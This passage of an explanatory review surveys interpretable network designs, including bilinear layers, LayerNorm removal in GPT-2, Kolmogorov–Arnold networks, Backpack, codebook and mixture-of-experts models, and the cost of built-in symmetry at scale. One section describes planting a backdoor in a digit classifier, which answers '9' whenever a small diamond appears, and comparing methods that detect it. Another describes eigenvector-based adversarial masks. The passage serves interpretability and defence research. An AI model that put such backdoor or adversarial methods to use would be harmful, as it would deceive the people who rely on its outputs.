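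Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give the wrong answer. They designed a faint pattern, or mask, that would make digits look like a 3 to the network. An eigenvector for 3 would be a poor mask by itself because it overlaps with other eigenvectors. They instead calculated a mask mᵢ that matches the chosen eigenvector and none of the others in a selected set:

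eⱼ·mᵢ = 1 if j = i, and 0 otherwise

Adding such masks to the test images reduced accuracy much more than adding the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network often classified the masked images as "3". The researchers designed the masks without running the network. In a network trained without noise, they could cause misclassifications by changing only pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always blank. These results are good evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the network computes.

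Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle that other researchers had solved for an ordinary network. A classifier labels digits "true" or "false" by a secret rule, which the analyst has to find. The rule labels an image "true" if it closely resembles one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The earlier solution combined several methods and relied on the training data and a hint. When Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, the only eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue was a picture of the 1. This is the closest their experiments come to comparing the effort needed to reverse engineer the two designs, but the puzzle suits bilinear layers unusually well, because an eigenvector's contribution to the output is also the same for a pattern and its negative.

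### A circuit for "not good"

A digit classifier has ten obvious outputs to analyse, but in a middle layer of a language model, the analyst first has to decide which output directions to study. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find these directions, so their analysis of language models doesn't rely on weights alone.

They studied a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on short, simple stories. In the fourth layer they found a feature that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. They could tell from the weights when it becomes active. Some of the layer's input features represent negation, and others make negative words such as "bad" more likely. The interaction between the two groups has a large positive weight, but each group has almost no effect by itself. So if the story seems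 to be heading towards "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer makes "good" more likely instead.

The matrix Q for this feature has two eigenvalues that are much larger in magnitude than the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. This is almost the same pattern as for the product x₁x₂, as expected for a circuit that needs two signals at once. The two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when counting only cases where the feature is active.

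The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested how well a few eigenvectors predict other features in models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75. As in the SoLU experiments, however, this measure favours strong activations. They left out inputs on which a feature was inactive, and the correlations were generally lower on those inputs.

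The result also depended heavily on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the usual measures of autoencoder quality hardly changed. An analyst with a poorly trained autoencoder could therefore wrongly conclude that the layer's computations are complicated.

### What bilinear layers cost

Bilinear layers reduce performance less than most other constraints do. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer language models that differed only in their MLP layers. One ordinary version used SwiGLU, the gated layer common in current models, and another used ReGLU, which has ReLU in the gate.

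| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6 per cent less data to match the bilinear model, but each step took longer, so the two performed almost equally well for the same training time. The bilinear model's disadvantage therefore matters mainly when data is scarce.

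An existing model's SwiGLU layers can also be made bilinear. SwiGLU's activation function is x · sigmoid(βx), where β is normally 1. When β is zero, the sigmoid is always ½ and the function becomes x/2, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually reduced β to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and then continued training. After 400 million tokens in total, its loss was about 0.05 nats higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change. The gap was still shrinking, and they had tried only one schedule for reducing β.

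Replacing the MLP layers still leaves softmax in the attention layers. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) removed it by computing two attention patterns without softmax and multiplying them together. In four models with about 500 million parameters each, switching between SwiGLU and bilinear MLP layers made almost no difference, while bilinear attention increased the data needed to reach the same loss by about 4 per cent. The models with bilinear attention also had about 10 per cent more parameters, and smaller models with bilinear attention did much worse than ordinary ones. Riggs suspects that the training settings for the smaller models favoured softmax, and estimates that the true difference lies between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better. All these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the effect on performance at that scale is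 unknown.

### Analysing several layers together

Stacking bilinear layers makes the algebra much harder. One layer multiplies inputs in pairs, two layers multiply up to four at a time, and L layers up to 2ᴸ. In a three-layer network with 256 inputs, a full table of the weights on these products would have more than 10¹⁹ entries for each output.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) analysed such a network without writing out the table. Their algorithm goes through the layers in turn and identifies the directions that matter to the network as a whole. They tested it on a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers. When they analysed each layer separately, the connections between layers seemed to use between 83 and 229 dimensions. Analysing the layers together reduced this to between 2 and 13. They could remove about 70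 per cent of the network's dimensions without losing accuracy.

The first two layers turned out to be almost linear. About 90 per cent of their weight, by size, was on products of an input and a constant, which only add inputs together. This let the researchers trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they looked like digits. It also means the example is weak evidence about networks whose early layers do more complicated work.

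In the paper's own results, these networks were between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks with the same number of layers (one to four), although the abstract says they are as accurate as ordinary networks. With four layers, they scored 86.5 per cent and the ReLU networks scored 88.0 per cent.

The same algebra can compare two entire networks. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the networks' weights to calculate a similarity score. The score equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor. Rearranging the neurons, for example, doesn't change it. The score measures how well the networks' outputs agree across all possible random inputs, but calculating it doesn't require running either network.

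One use is to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. The researchers taught a house-number classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trick worked 96 per cent of the time, and the network otherwise behaved normally. They then measured how sharply different methods separated versions of the network saved before and after this training, with higher numbers meaning a clearer separation:

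| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Comparing outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Comparing the weight matrices directly | 0.15 |
| Similarity score for the whole network | 0.24 |
| Similarity score for the answer "9" only | 0.43 |
| Comparing outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last method did best, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance. The similarity score requires an earlier, clean version of the network for comparison, and it showed that the answer "9" had changed but not which weights were responsible. The researchers also tracked the training of a two-layer language model with attention layers but no MLP layers.

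Only a few researchers have worked on these methods. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of this kind of mathematics, counts three substantive works on interpretability. None of the experiments reverse engineered a complete language model. Pearce and colleagues caution that an eigenvector may not have a single meaning, and that forcing the eigenvectors to be perpendicular may make complicated layers harder to interpret.

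### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

LayerNorm is another obstacle to reading weights. Most of what it does is linear, so researchers can fold it into the neighbouring weights. But it also divides by the standard deviation, σ, which depends on everything in the residual stream, so the effect of one part of a model depends on the outputs of all the others.

Suppose an attention head adds 6 to a token's score, the rest of the model adds 10, and the model divides the total by σ. If σ is 4, the final score is 16/4 = 4, and the head seems to have contributed 6/4 = 1.5. But removing the head also changes σ. If σ falls to 2.5, the score without the head is 10/2.5 = 4, so removing the head doesn't change the final score.

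Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ with a constant, its average over a sample of text. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair, so Heimersheim did it gradually:

1. Replace σ in the inputs to one MLP layer, train briefly so that the model can recover, and continue with the next layer.
2. Do the same for the inputs to the attention queries and keys, then for the values, which are more sensitive.
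3. Replace σ in the final LayerNorm, just before the model's predictions.
4. Remove a temporary exception for the first token and for tokens that mark the end of a text, where σ is unusually large.

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small took about 500 million tokens of extra training and two hours on one graphics processor. The resulting loss was 0.03 to 0.05 nats higher than in a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is like reducing the model from 117 to 93 million parameters, and doesn't expect companies to accept that in their products. The aim was to give researchers a simpler model to study.

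Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They added a penalty during training that kept σ similar across tokens.

| Model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.01 | 3.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.74 | 2.76 | 0.03 |
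| GPT-2 Large | 2.62 | 2.64 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.48 | 2.51 | 0.03 |

These losses are for text like that used in the extra training. Both versions of each model had the same amount of extra training, and training for longer didn't close the gap. On a broader collection of text, the average loss of the largest model without LayerNorm rose to 130 nats, although its median loss was close to the original's. A handful of passages on which the model was confidently and extremely wrong raised the average, which returned to normal once the researchers removed passages with unusual characters.

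### Which analyses improved

The clearest gain was in direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes directly to the score for the next token. In the original GPT-2 Small, the estimates for attention heads differed from the true effect by an average of 49 per cent. Without LayerNorm, the error was necessarily zero, because each part's contribution is just added to the score.

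To find out which activations matter, researchers can copy an activation from one prompt's run into another's and see how the prediction changes. Attribution patching is a faster method that estimates this change from the slope of the model's output. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for errors in these estimates, but Baroni and colleagues found errors of about the same size in models without it. The likely cause is the other nonlinear parts, which they had not changed.

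Removing LayerNorm also changed how the models work. GPT-2 has a few "confidence neurons" that adjust how certain its predictions are by changing σ. Switching them off had no effect in the new models, which were overconfident. The first token of a text no longer had unusually large activations, but many attention heads still focused on it. The share of heads that gave it at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55 to 45 per cent. An explanation of a new model may therefore not hold for the original.

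*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a procedure that reduces LayerNorm's effect more gradually throughout the model. It gave similar losses at all four sizes when the final LayerNorm stayed in place. But the final LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution inexact, so keeping it gives up the clearest benefit of removing LayerNorm.

### Learning a curve for each connection

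Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) take a different approach. An ordinary network has a weight on each connection and a fixed activation function in each neuron. A KAN instead learns a separate curve for every connection, and its neurons only add up the results. A two-layer KAN computes

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_q,p(x_p))

where each φ and Φ is a function of a single number, so an analyst can plot it as a graph.

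For example, a KAN can compute the product x₁x₂ with straight lines in the first layer and two parabolas in the second, because x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Someone who recognised these shapes could write down the formula. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, researchers can sometimes remove the unneeded connections from a trained KAN and replace the remaining curves with standard functions, which turns the network into a short equation.

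KANs can do very well on small problems of this kind. In *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a KAN that learned to square numbers had a mean squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary network, and used less than 1 per cent of the ordinary network's arithmetic. But squaring is an ideal test for a KAN, because a single curve can represent it.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* cites a 2025 assessment by Hou and colleagues, who found that as networks or their inputs grow, KANs often need much more compute, train less reliably and perform worse than ordinary MLPs. Larger KANs are also harder to analyse. A layer connecting 512 inputs to 2,048 neurons would have more than a million curves. Each curve is easy to plot, but its meaning depends on what its input represents, and in later layers that input is itself a sum of hundreds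 of other curves.

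## Language models built from separable parts (2023–2025)

Bilinear layers and KANs simplify a network's arithmetic, but a language model still mixes many signals in its residual stream, so even a readable weight may connect signals that nobody can name. Three designs from 2023 to 2025 limit this mixing. Backpack models add up fixed vectors for each word, codebook models replace activations with entries from a list, and expert models send each token through a few of many small networks. What the vectors, entries and experts represent is learned during training, unlike in models that predict through human-named concepts.

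### Backpack models

In an ordinary transformer, the influence of the word "nurse" on a later prediction passes through many layers and mixes with the rest of the sentence. Changing its embedding can have different effects in different sentences. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, let each word affect the prediction only through 16 "sense vectors", which are the same in every text. To predict the token after position i, the model computes

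oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the word at position j, and the weight αₗᵢⱼ is never negative. Multiplying oᵢ by a fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token.

Each sense therefore always pushes the scores in the same direction, by an amount that depends on its weight in the sentence. Suppose one sense of "nurse" favours "she" over "he" by 3 points at full weight. In a sentence that gives it a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 points to the score gap, which multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by e^1.5, or about 4.5. At a weight of 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about 1.35. Halving the sense vector reduces these factors to about 2.1 and 1.16. The weights for the same text don't change, because a separate network computes them without using the sense vectors.

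An analyst can interpret a sense by listing the tokens whose scores it raises most. For "science", one sense's list includes "fiction" and another's includes "settled". These lists are incomplete because every sense affects the scores of all 50,257 tokens. Senses with the same number often have similar roles across words, possibly because one small network generates them all.

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many job titles carried a gender stereotype. In prompts such as "My CEO said that", the Backpack model gave one pronoun 4.34 times the probability of the other on average. Removing sense 10 reduced this ratio to 2.88, and adjusting sense 10 separately for each job reduced the ratio to 2.16. A comparable edit to an ordinary transformer reduced the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. They also replaced the Apple association in the senses of "MacBook" with an HP association, and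 the model then wrote about HP's MacBooks. They show sample texts for this edit but no success rate.

The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters and a perplexity of 20.1. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) An ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters has a perplexity of 20.2, so by this measure the Backpack performs like an ordinary model 0.73 times its size. The Backpack is better at predicting the last words of passages (37.5 per cent correct, compared with 34.9) but worse on a grammar test (76.3, compared with 81.9).

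The Backpack also contains those 124 million parameters, in the transformer that computes the weights. An analyst can see exactly how much each sense contributed to a prediction, but not why it received that weight. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a weighted sum can handle even negation, as long as the weighting network detects the "not" and redistributes the weights. In that case, the opaque part of the model interprets the sentence. They state that neither Backpacks nor any other architecture is inherently interpretable.

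The smallest Backpack beat its inner transformer by 2.9 points of perplexity, but the largest beat its own by only 0.1, so the extra parameters may help less as models grow. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) narrows the gap with transformers by allowing negative weights. This weakens the original guarantee, because a sense that raises the score of "she" in one sentence could now lower it in another.

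### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) instead restricted the activations inside a transformer. They inserted lists of vectors, called codebooks, at chosen points in a trained model, such as the output of each attention head. At each token, the model replaces the activation with the sum of the k vectors in the codebook that are closest to it in direction. They then fine-tuned the whole model to work with this restriction.

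For example, suppose k is 1, the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 1). The first code is closer, so the model passes on (1, 0) and the weaker signal disappears. LayerNorm can amplify weak signals in SoLU models, but here it has none to amplify because each code is either on or off.

The clearest test used an artificial language with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. The transformer had only 128 neurons in each MLP layer, but its codebooks contained codes for individual states and for digits within a state's name. Codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best neurons. Replacing the codes in the MLP layers with those for a different state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to states that could follow the new one.

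However, this model used only one code at a time, and only 64 per cent of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97 per cent for the ordinary model. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised the figure to 96 per cent, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder to interpret than a single code.

Tamkin and colleagues also steered a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They looked for codes that were active throughout passages on one topic. At each attention head with such a code, they switched it on in place of either one or all of the eight active codes. The table shows how often the generated texts mentioned the topic.

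| Topic | No change (%) | One code replaced (%) | All codes replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55 | 75 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90 |
| Songs | 20 | 32.5 | 85 |

The codes clearly affect the topic, and in the published examples the topic often appears only where it fits the story. But the percentages come from a simple word-based classifier, so they don't measure how well the texts read. They also don't rule out other functions for the codes.

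With codebooks, the model's loss was 2.74 nats, compared with 2.41 without them. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters reached 2.72, so codebooks made the model perform like one about 40% of its size. Using 64 codes per head instead of eight reduced the loss to 2.55. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* points out that nobody has reported results for larger language models.

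### How experts divide the work

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router, usually a single matrix, computes a score for each expert from the residual stream, and the model runs only those with the highest scores. The layer's output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert that the model skips.

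Companies use experts because experts let a model store more parameters without doing more arithmetic for each token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten highest-ranked models with published designs on one benchmarking site all used experts. If experts also make models easier to interpret, companies would get that benefit from a design they already use.

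An expert that receives only Python code doesn't need neurons for French poetry, and features in different experts can't interfere when only one of those experts is running. Adding experts should therefore narrow the range of inputs each one handles. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes this pattern in image classifiers. With 32 experts, one of them handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, but as the number rose to 1,024, experts increasingly specialised in a single class.

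### Monet

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) took this idea much further, with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing them separately would take too much memory, so Monet builds each expert from two halves. In one version, each expert combines one of 512 first layers with one of 512 second layers, giving 512 × 512 combinations. The router chooses each half independently.

The researchers tested whether experts hold separate knowledge by deleting those that the router used mainly for one subject. In a model trained on code, deleting the experts for one programming language reduced the share of problems it could solve in that language by 9 to 31 percentage points. The share it could solve in the other languages fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 points on average.

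A similar test with school and university subjects is less convincing. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score by 5.5 points, and deleting the computer science experts lowered the computer science score by only 1.1 points. But models of this size scored only about 35 per cent on the exam, where guessing gives 25 per cent, so there was little knowledge to remove.

The published examples of experts also vary in quality. One expert responds consistently to the names of US states. For another, labelled "Bay Areas", seven of the ten example tokens are the word "Water", mostly in the names of water agencies.

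Monet scored slightly below ordinary models at all three sizes the researchers tried, even though it had slightly more parameters. On eight standard tests, the better version with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 47.8 per cent, compared with 48.4 per cent for an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. At about 4 billion parameters, the averages were 51.1 and 52.0 per cent.

### MoE-X

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, which has only eight experts, two of which run at a time. The paper treats the experts as one wide MLP in which most neurons are switched off. MoE-X switches off even more neurons by using ReLU in its experts and choosing the experts that its router estimates would have the fewest active neurons.

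The researchers tested it on chess, where they could check neurons against the known position of the pieces. They trained models on written records of games and calculated two scores. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron tracks each fact about the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
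| Ordinary (GELU) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Standard experts account for nearly all of the gain in coverage. ReLU accounts for most of the further gain in reconstruction and raised the score to 0.829 without the new router. All the models used the same number of parameters per token, but those with experts had more in total.

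Monet scored below the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't work independently because they are built from shared halves. But the test scores neurons, and Monet's designers wanted analysts to interpret whole experts, so the result doesn't contradict the deletion experiments.

On ordinary text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 22.83 for GPT-2 (lower is better), but it had the advantage of using 180 million parameters per token to GPT-2's 124 million. A standard expert model of the same size as MoE-X scored 18.36. At the next size up, MoE-X scored 14.78 and the standard expert model 15.43, so MoE-X's changes do not clearly worsen perplexity relative to other expert models.

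Yang and colleagues also had a language model describe what activates each neuron and then predict which new texts would activate it. This test included weak activations, unlike the SoLU test. The small MoE-X scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the larger MoE-X scored better.

### Do experts reduce superposition?

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained toy models to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. The ordinary model represented more features than it had dimensions, which is called superposition. Models that split the same dimensions among several experts represented fewer features per dimension, and the number fell with more experts. But the ordinary model reconstructed its input more accurately, so part of the reduction in superposition came from storing less. The gap in accuracy shrank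 as the number of experts grew.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech, they searched for the neuron that best predicted whether the concept was present. Single neurons in expert models often did almost as well as groups of 64, while those in ordinary models did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token.

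The comparison somewhat favors expert models. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They also chose the best expert for each concept. A model can contain a clean neuron for every concept they tested even if most of its other neurons are mixed.

They then had a language model write a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts. A second model could use most of these labels to recognise texts on which the expert was active. On prompts written to match an expert's label, that expert was usually among the eight in its layer that most raised the score of the expected word. The router didn't select the expert at all in 80 per cent of prompts written for other experts. This figure is weak evidence, because the model tested uses 8 of 64 experts per token, so random selection would skip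 a given expert 88 per cent of the time.

After studying six models, Ye and colleagues argued instead that analysts should study the path a token takes through the experts in successive layers. They regard single experts as polysemantic, mainly on the basis of earlier research. In one model, colons took different paths in Python code, in times of day and before lists. In another, the English and Chinese words for "overseas" shared a path through nine layers.

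Paths may have clearer meanings partly because there are so many of them. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, about 35 trillion paths are possible. The two studies are compatible, since an expert can serve several purposes even if some of its neurons have only one. Together they support the idea that experts make some neurons easier to read, but not that each expert has a single meaning.

### Which part becomes readable

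| Design | Readable | Still opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack | How much each word's senses add to the scores for the next token | The transformer that computes the weights |
| Codebook | Which codes are active at a given point | How the layers compute one set of codes from another |
| Experts | Which experts process a token, and sometimes what they add | Attention, and most of the computation inside each expert |

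None of these designs simplifies the connections that produce the readable parts, as setting most weights to zero is meant to do. Routers' choices come closest to being explained, because a router is a single matrix and an analyst can separate the part of the residual stream that affects its choice from the part that doesn't. Ye and colleagues did this and found that the part with no effect on one layer's choice predicted the next layer's expert 65 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the part that affected the choice. Explaining a token's whole path therefore still requires knowing how each layer changes the stream.

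## What built-in symmetry costs in accuracy as models grow (2023–2026)

Group convolution improved accuracy on small datasets, but large models train on far more data. If built-in symmetry made large models much less accurate, few people would use it, however easy the models were to interpret. Since 2023, several research groups have tested how its effect on accuracy changes with scale.

### Why scale could help or hurt

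Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, describe training as narrowing down a set of candidate functions. An ordinary network starts with almost every possible function, including ones that predict a different energy when a molecule is rotated. An equivariant network excludes these from the start. If the symmetry is real, the excluded functions are all wrong, so training should need fewer examples. It may also need less compute, even with unlimited data.

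Critics of built-in symmetry often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that, in the long run, general methods that use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. A large network can learn a symmetry from its data, especially with data augmentation (randomly rotating or otherwise transforming the training examples). Building the symmetry in can make a network harder to train or slower to run. The data may also lack the symmetry. Photographs, for example, are usually upright, and a network that ignores orientation can't use that fact.

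To measure the effect of scale, researchers train many models with different amounts of compute and fit a power law to the results:

L = F / C^γ

Here L is the loss on test data, C is the training compute in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and F and γ are fitted numbers. If two designs have the same exponent γ, the ratio of their losses is the same at every level of compute. If the exponents differ, the design with the larger one improves relative to the other as compute increases.

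### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues chose a task with an exact symmetry. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. Each object's surface is made of small triangles. A model receives the positions of the triangles' corners at two moments and predicts their positions at the next. If the whole scene rotates, including the direction of gravity, the correct answer rotates with it.

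They compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and fitted these laws:

- ordinary transformer: L = 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap, so the experiment does not clearly show whether the gap widens or narrows. Throughout the range, the equivariant transformer's loss was roughly half that of the ordinary one. This is a large advantage, since halving the loss with an exponent of 0.268 takes about 13 times as much compute.

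However, the comparison measures FLOPs rather than training time. The equivariant transformer uses many small operations that run inefficiently on current hardware. At the same FLOP count, it could take up to ten times as long to train, which would cancel most of its advantage unless someone wrote faster software.

A second experiment fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the amount of distinct training data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens, with one token for each triangle. Without data augmentation, the equivariant transformer's lead grew as the amount of data shrank. With augmentation, an ordinary transformer trained on the same few scenes thousands of times, with a new random transformation each time, did as well as the equivariant one. When there was enough data to use each scene only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer stayed ahead. In this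 task, augmentation made up for the ordinary transformer's greater need for data but not its greater need for compute.

The best equivariant model for a given amount of compute also had fewer free parameters, because weight sharing uses each parameter in about ten times as many operations. This difference shrank as compute grew. The experiments covered only one task, and the largest used about a millionth of the compute of the largest language models of the time.

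### Atomic force fields

A force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Rotating the whole group rotates the forces with it but leaves the energy unchanged. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on a collection of 34 million molecules. All four repeatedly update each atom's activations using information about nearby atoms.

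| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent γ | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Has to learn it | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Stores vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Stores vectors and more detailed quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

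Here the exponents clearly differ, so the equivariant networks' advantage grows with scale. The gap also widened when measured by training time instead of FLOPs, which answers part of the objection about inefficient hardware.

It is less clear how much of the difference comes from symmetry. GemNet-OC, for example, combines information about four atoms at a time, which could help with or without symmetry. Adding layers made the unconstrained network worse but improved the equivariant ones. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because they trained unstably, so the network tested may not be the strongest unconstrained alternative. In a closer comparison, they let eSEN store more detailed rotating quantities, and its exponent rose. But both versions of eSEN were equivariant, so this shows the value of richer features, not of symmetry itself.

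They also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by adding a penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This left the exponent for compute unchanged, and training took six times as much computation. In another experiment, they trained on 1 per cent of the molecules for 100 passes. Augmentation stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting and brought its exponent back to about 0.14, but no higher, and eSEN's lead continued to grow with compute.

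These exponents may not carry over to other datasets. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained three force-field designs on between 10,000 and 1.16 million atomic structures. How fast the loss fell with more data depended on the quantity predicted, the method of choosing training structures and the test set, as well as the design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's models were also small enough to fit on a single graphics processor. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results are therefore good evidence that the benefit of symmetry can grow with scale, but not that it usually does.

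### Leading models without built-in symmetry

Some designers of scientific models have nevertheless dropped built-in symmetry. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had a structure module that used a separate set of axes for each amino acid. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced this module with a diffusion model that has no equivariant processing. The diffusion model starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise.

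AlphaFold 3's designers found that the model did not need built-in rotational symmetry, and omitted it to keep the design simple. They had already seen that removing most of the structure module's complexity from AlphaFold 2 reduced accuracy only modestly. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold-Multimer, the version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, which shows that a leading model can do without the built-in symmetry. But the designers also changed much of the rest of the system, so the result does not show that omitting the symmetry improved accuracy.

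AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts the mirror image of the correct molecule. On one benchmark it made such errors in 4.4 per cent of cases, even though its designers penalised them when ranking predictions. The model's lack of built-in rotational symmetry does not explain these errors. No rotation turns a chiral molecule into its mirror image, so a network could be perfectly equivariant to rotation and still predict the wrong one.

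Wang, Elhag and colleagues (2023), in *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, trained a general-purpose transformer to predict the atom positions of conformers, the three-dimensional shapes that a molecule can take. The best earlier model, Torsional Diffusion, predicted how far parts of a molecule turn around its bonds and relied on other software for the rest of the structure. On drug-like molecules, an average of 55.2 per cent of Torsional Diffusion's shapes were close to a reference shape. The figure was 57.4 per cent for the smallest new model, with 13 million parameters, and 66.8 per cent for the largest, with 242 million. The new models also gave better results for the same running time.

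Wang and colleagues then investigated how a network without built-in symmetry could do so well. They turned the training molecules in three ways and left the test molecules alone:

- Turning every molecule by the same amount hardly affected the results.
- Turning each molecule once, by its own random amount, made them worse.
- Turning each molecule by a new random amount in every pass reduced performance slightly, and a larger model recovered most of the loss.

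The original molecules therefore seem to share a hidden orientation, perhaps because of the simulations that produced them. The network succeeded partly because it didn't have to learn about rotation. The larger model's recovery supports the bitter lesson, but it also shows that learning the symmetry used up some of the model's capacity.

Equivariant models remained competitive. Hassan, Shenoy and colleagues (2024), in *ET-Flow*, combined equivariance with a different training method and produced more precise shapes with a smaller, faster model. *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that, when different attention blocks were tested within one transformer design, exact equivariance could improve the results but required significantly more compute. The conformer experiments do not settle which approach is better, but they show that the choice depends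 on speed as well as accuracy.

### Mirrored and rotated photographs

Building symmetry into a network usually increases the arithmetic it does for each free weight. *Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) avoids this for mirror symmetry by storing features in a different form.

Mirroring a two-pixel image swaps its pixels, as in the earlier example of the tying rule. With weights of 3 for the direct connections and 1 for the crossing ones, the layer needs four multiplications to turn the input (5, 2) into (17, 11). If the network instead stores the sum and difference of the inputs, 7 and 3, the layer needs only two multiplications, the sum by 3 + 1 = 4 and the difference by 3 − 1 = 2. The results, 28 and 6, are the sum and difference of 17 and 11. The same method halves the arithmetic in a linear layer of any size.

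The network converts each sum and difference back into a mirrored pair of neurons before applying the activation function. An analyst who studies the neurons at that point still finds exact copies.

Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, extended the method to quarter turns and reflections together, which gives eight versions of every feature. This cuts a linear layer's arithmetic by a factor of 5.33 and its weights by a factor of eight. They used these layers only in the first half of each network. The "invariant" networks then combined the eight versions into features that stay the same when the image turns, and processed the result with ordinary layers. In the "hybrid" networks, the later layers had no constraint and could use orientation.

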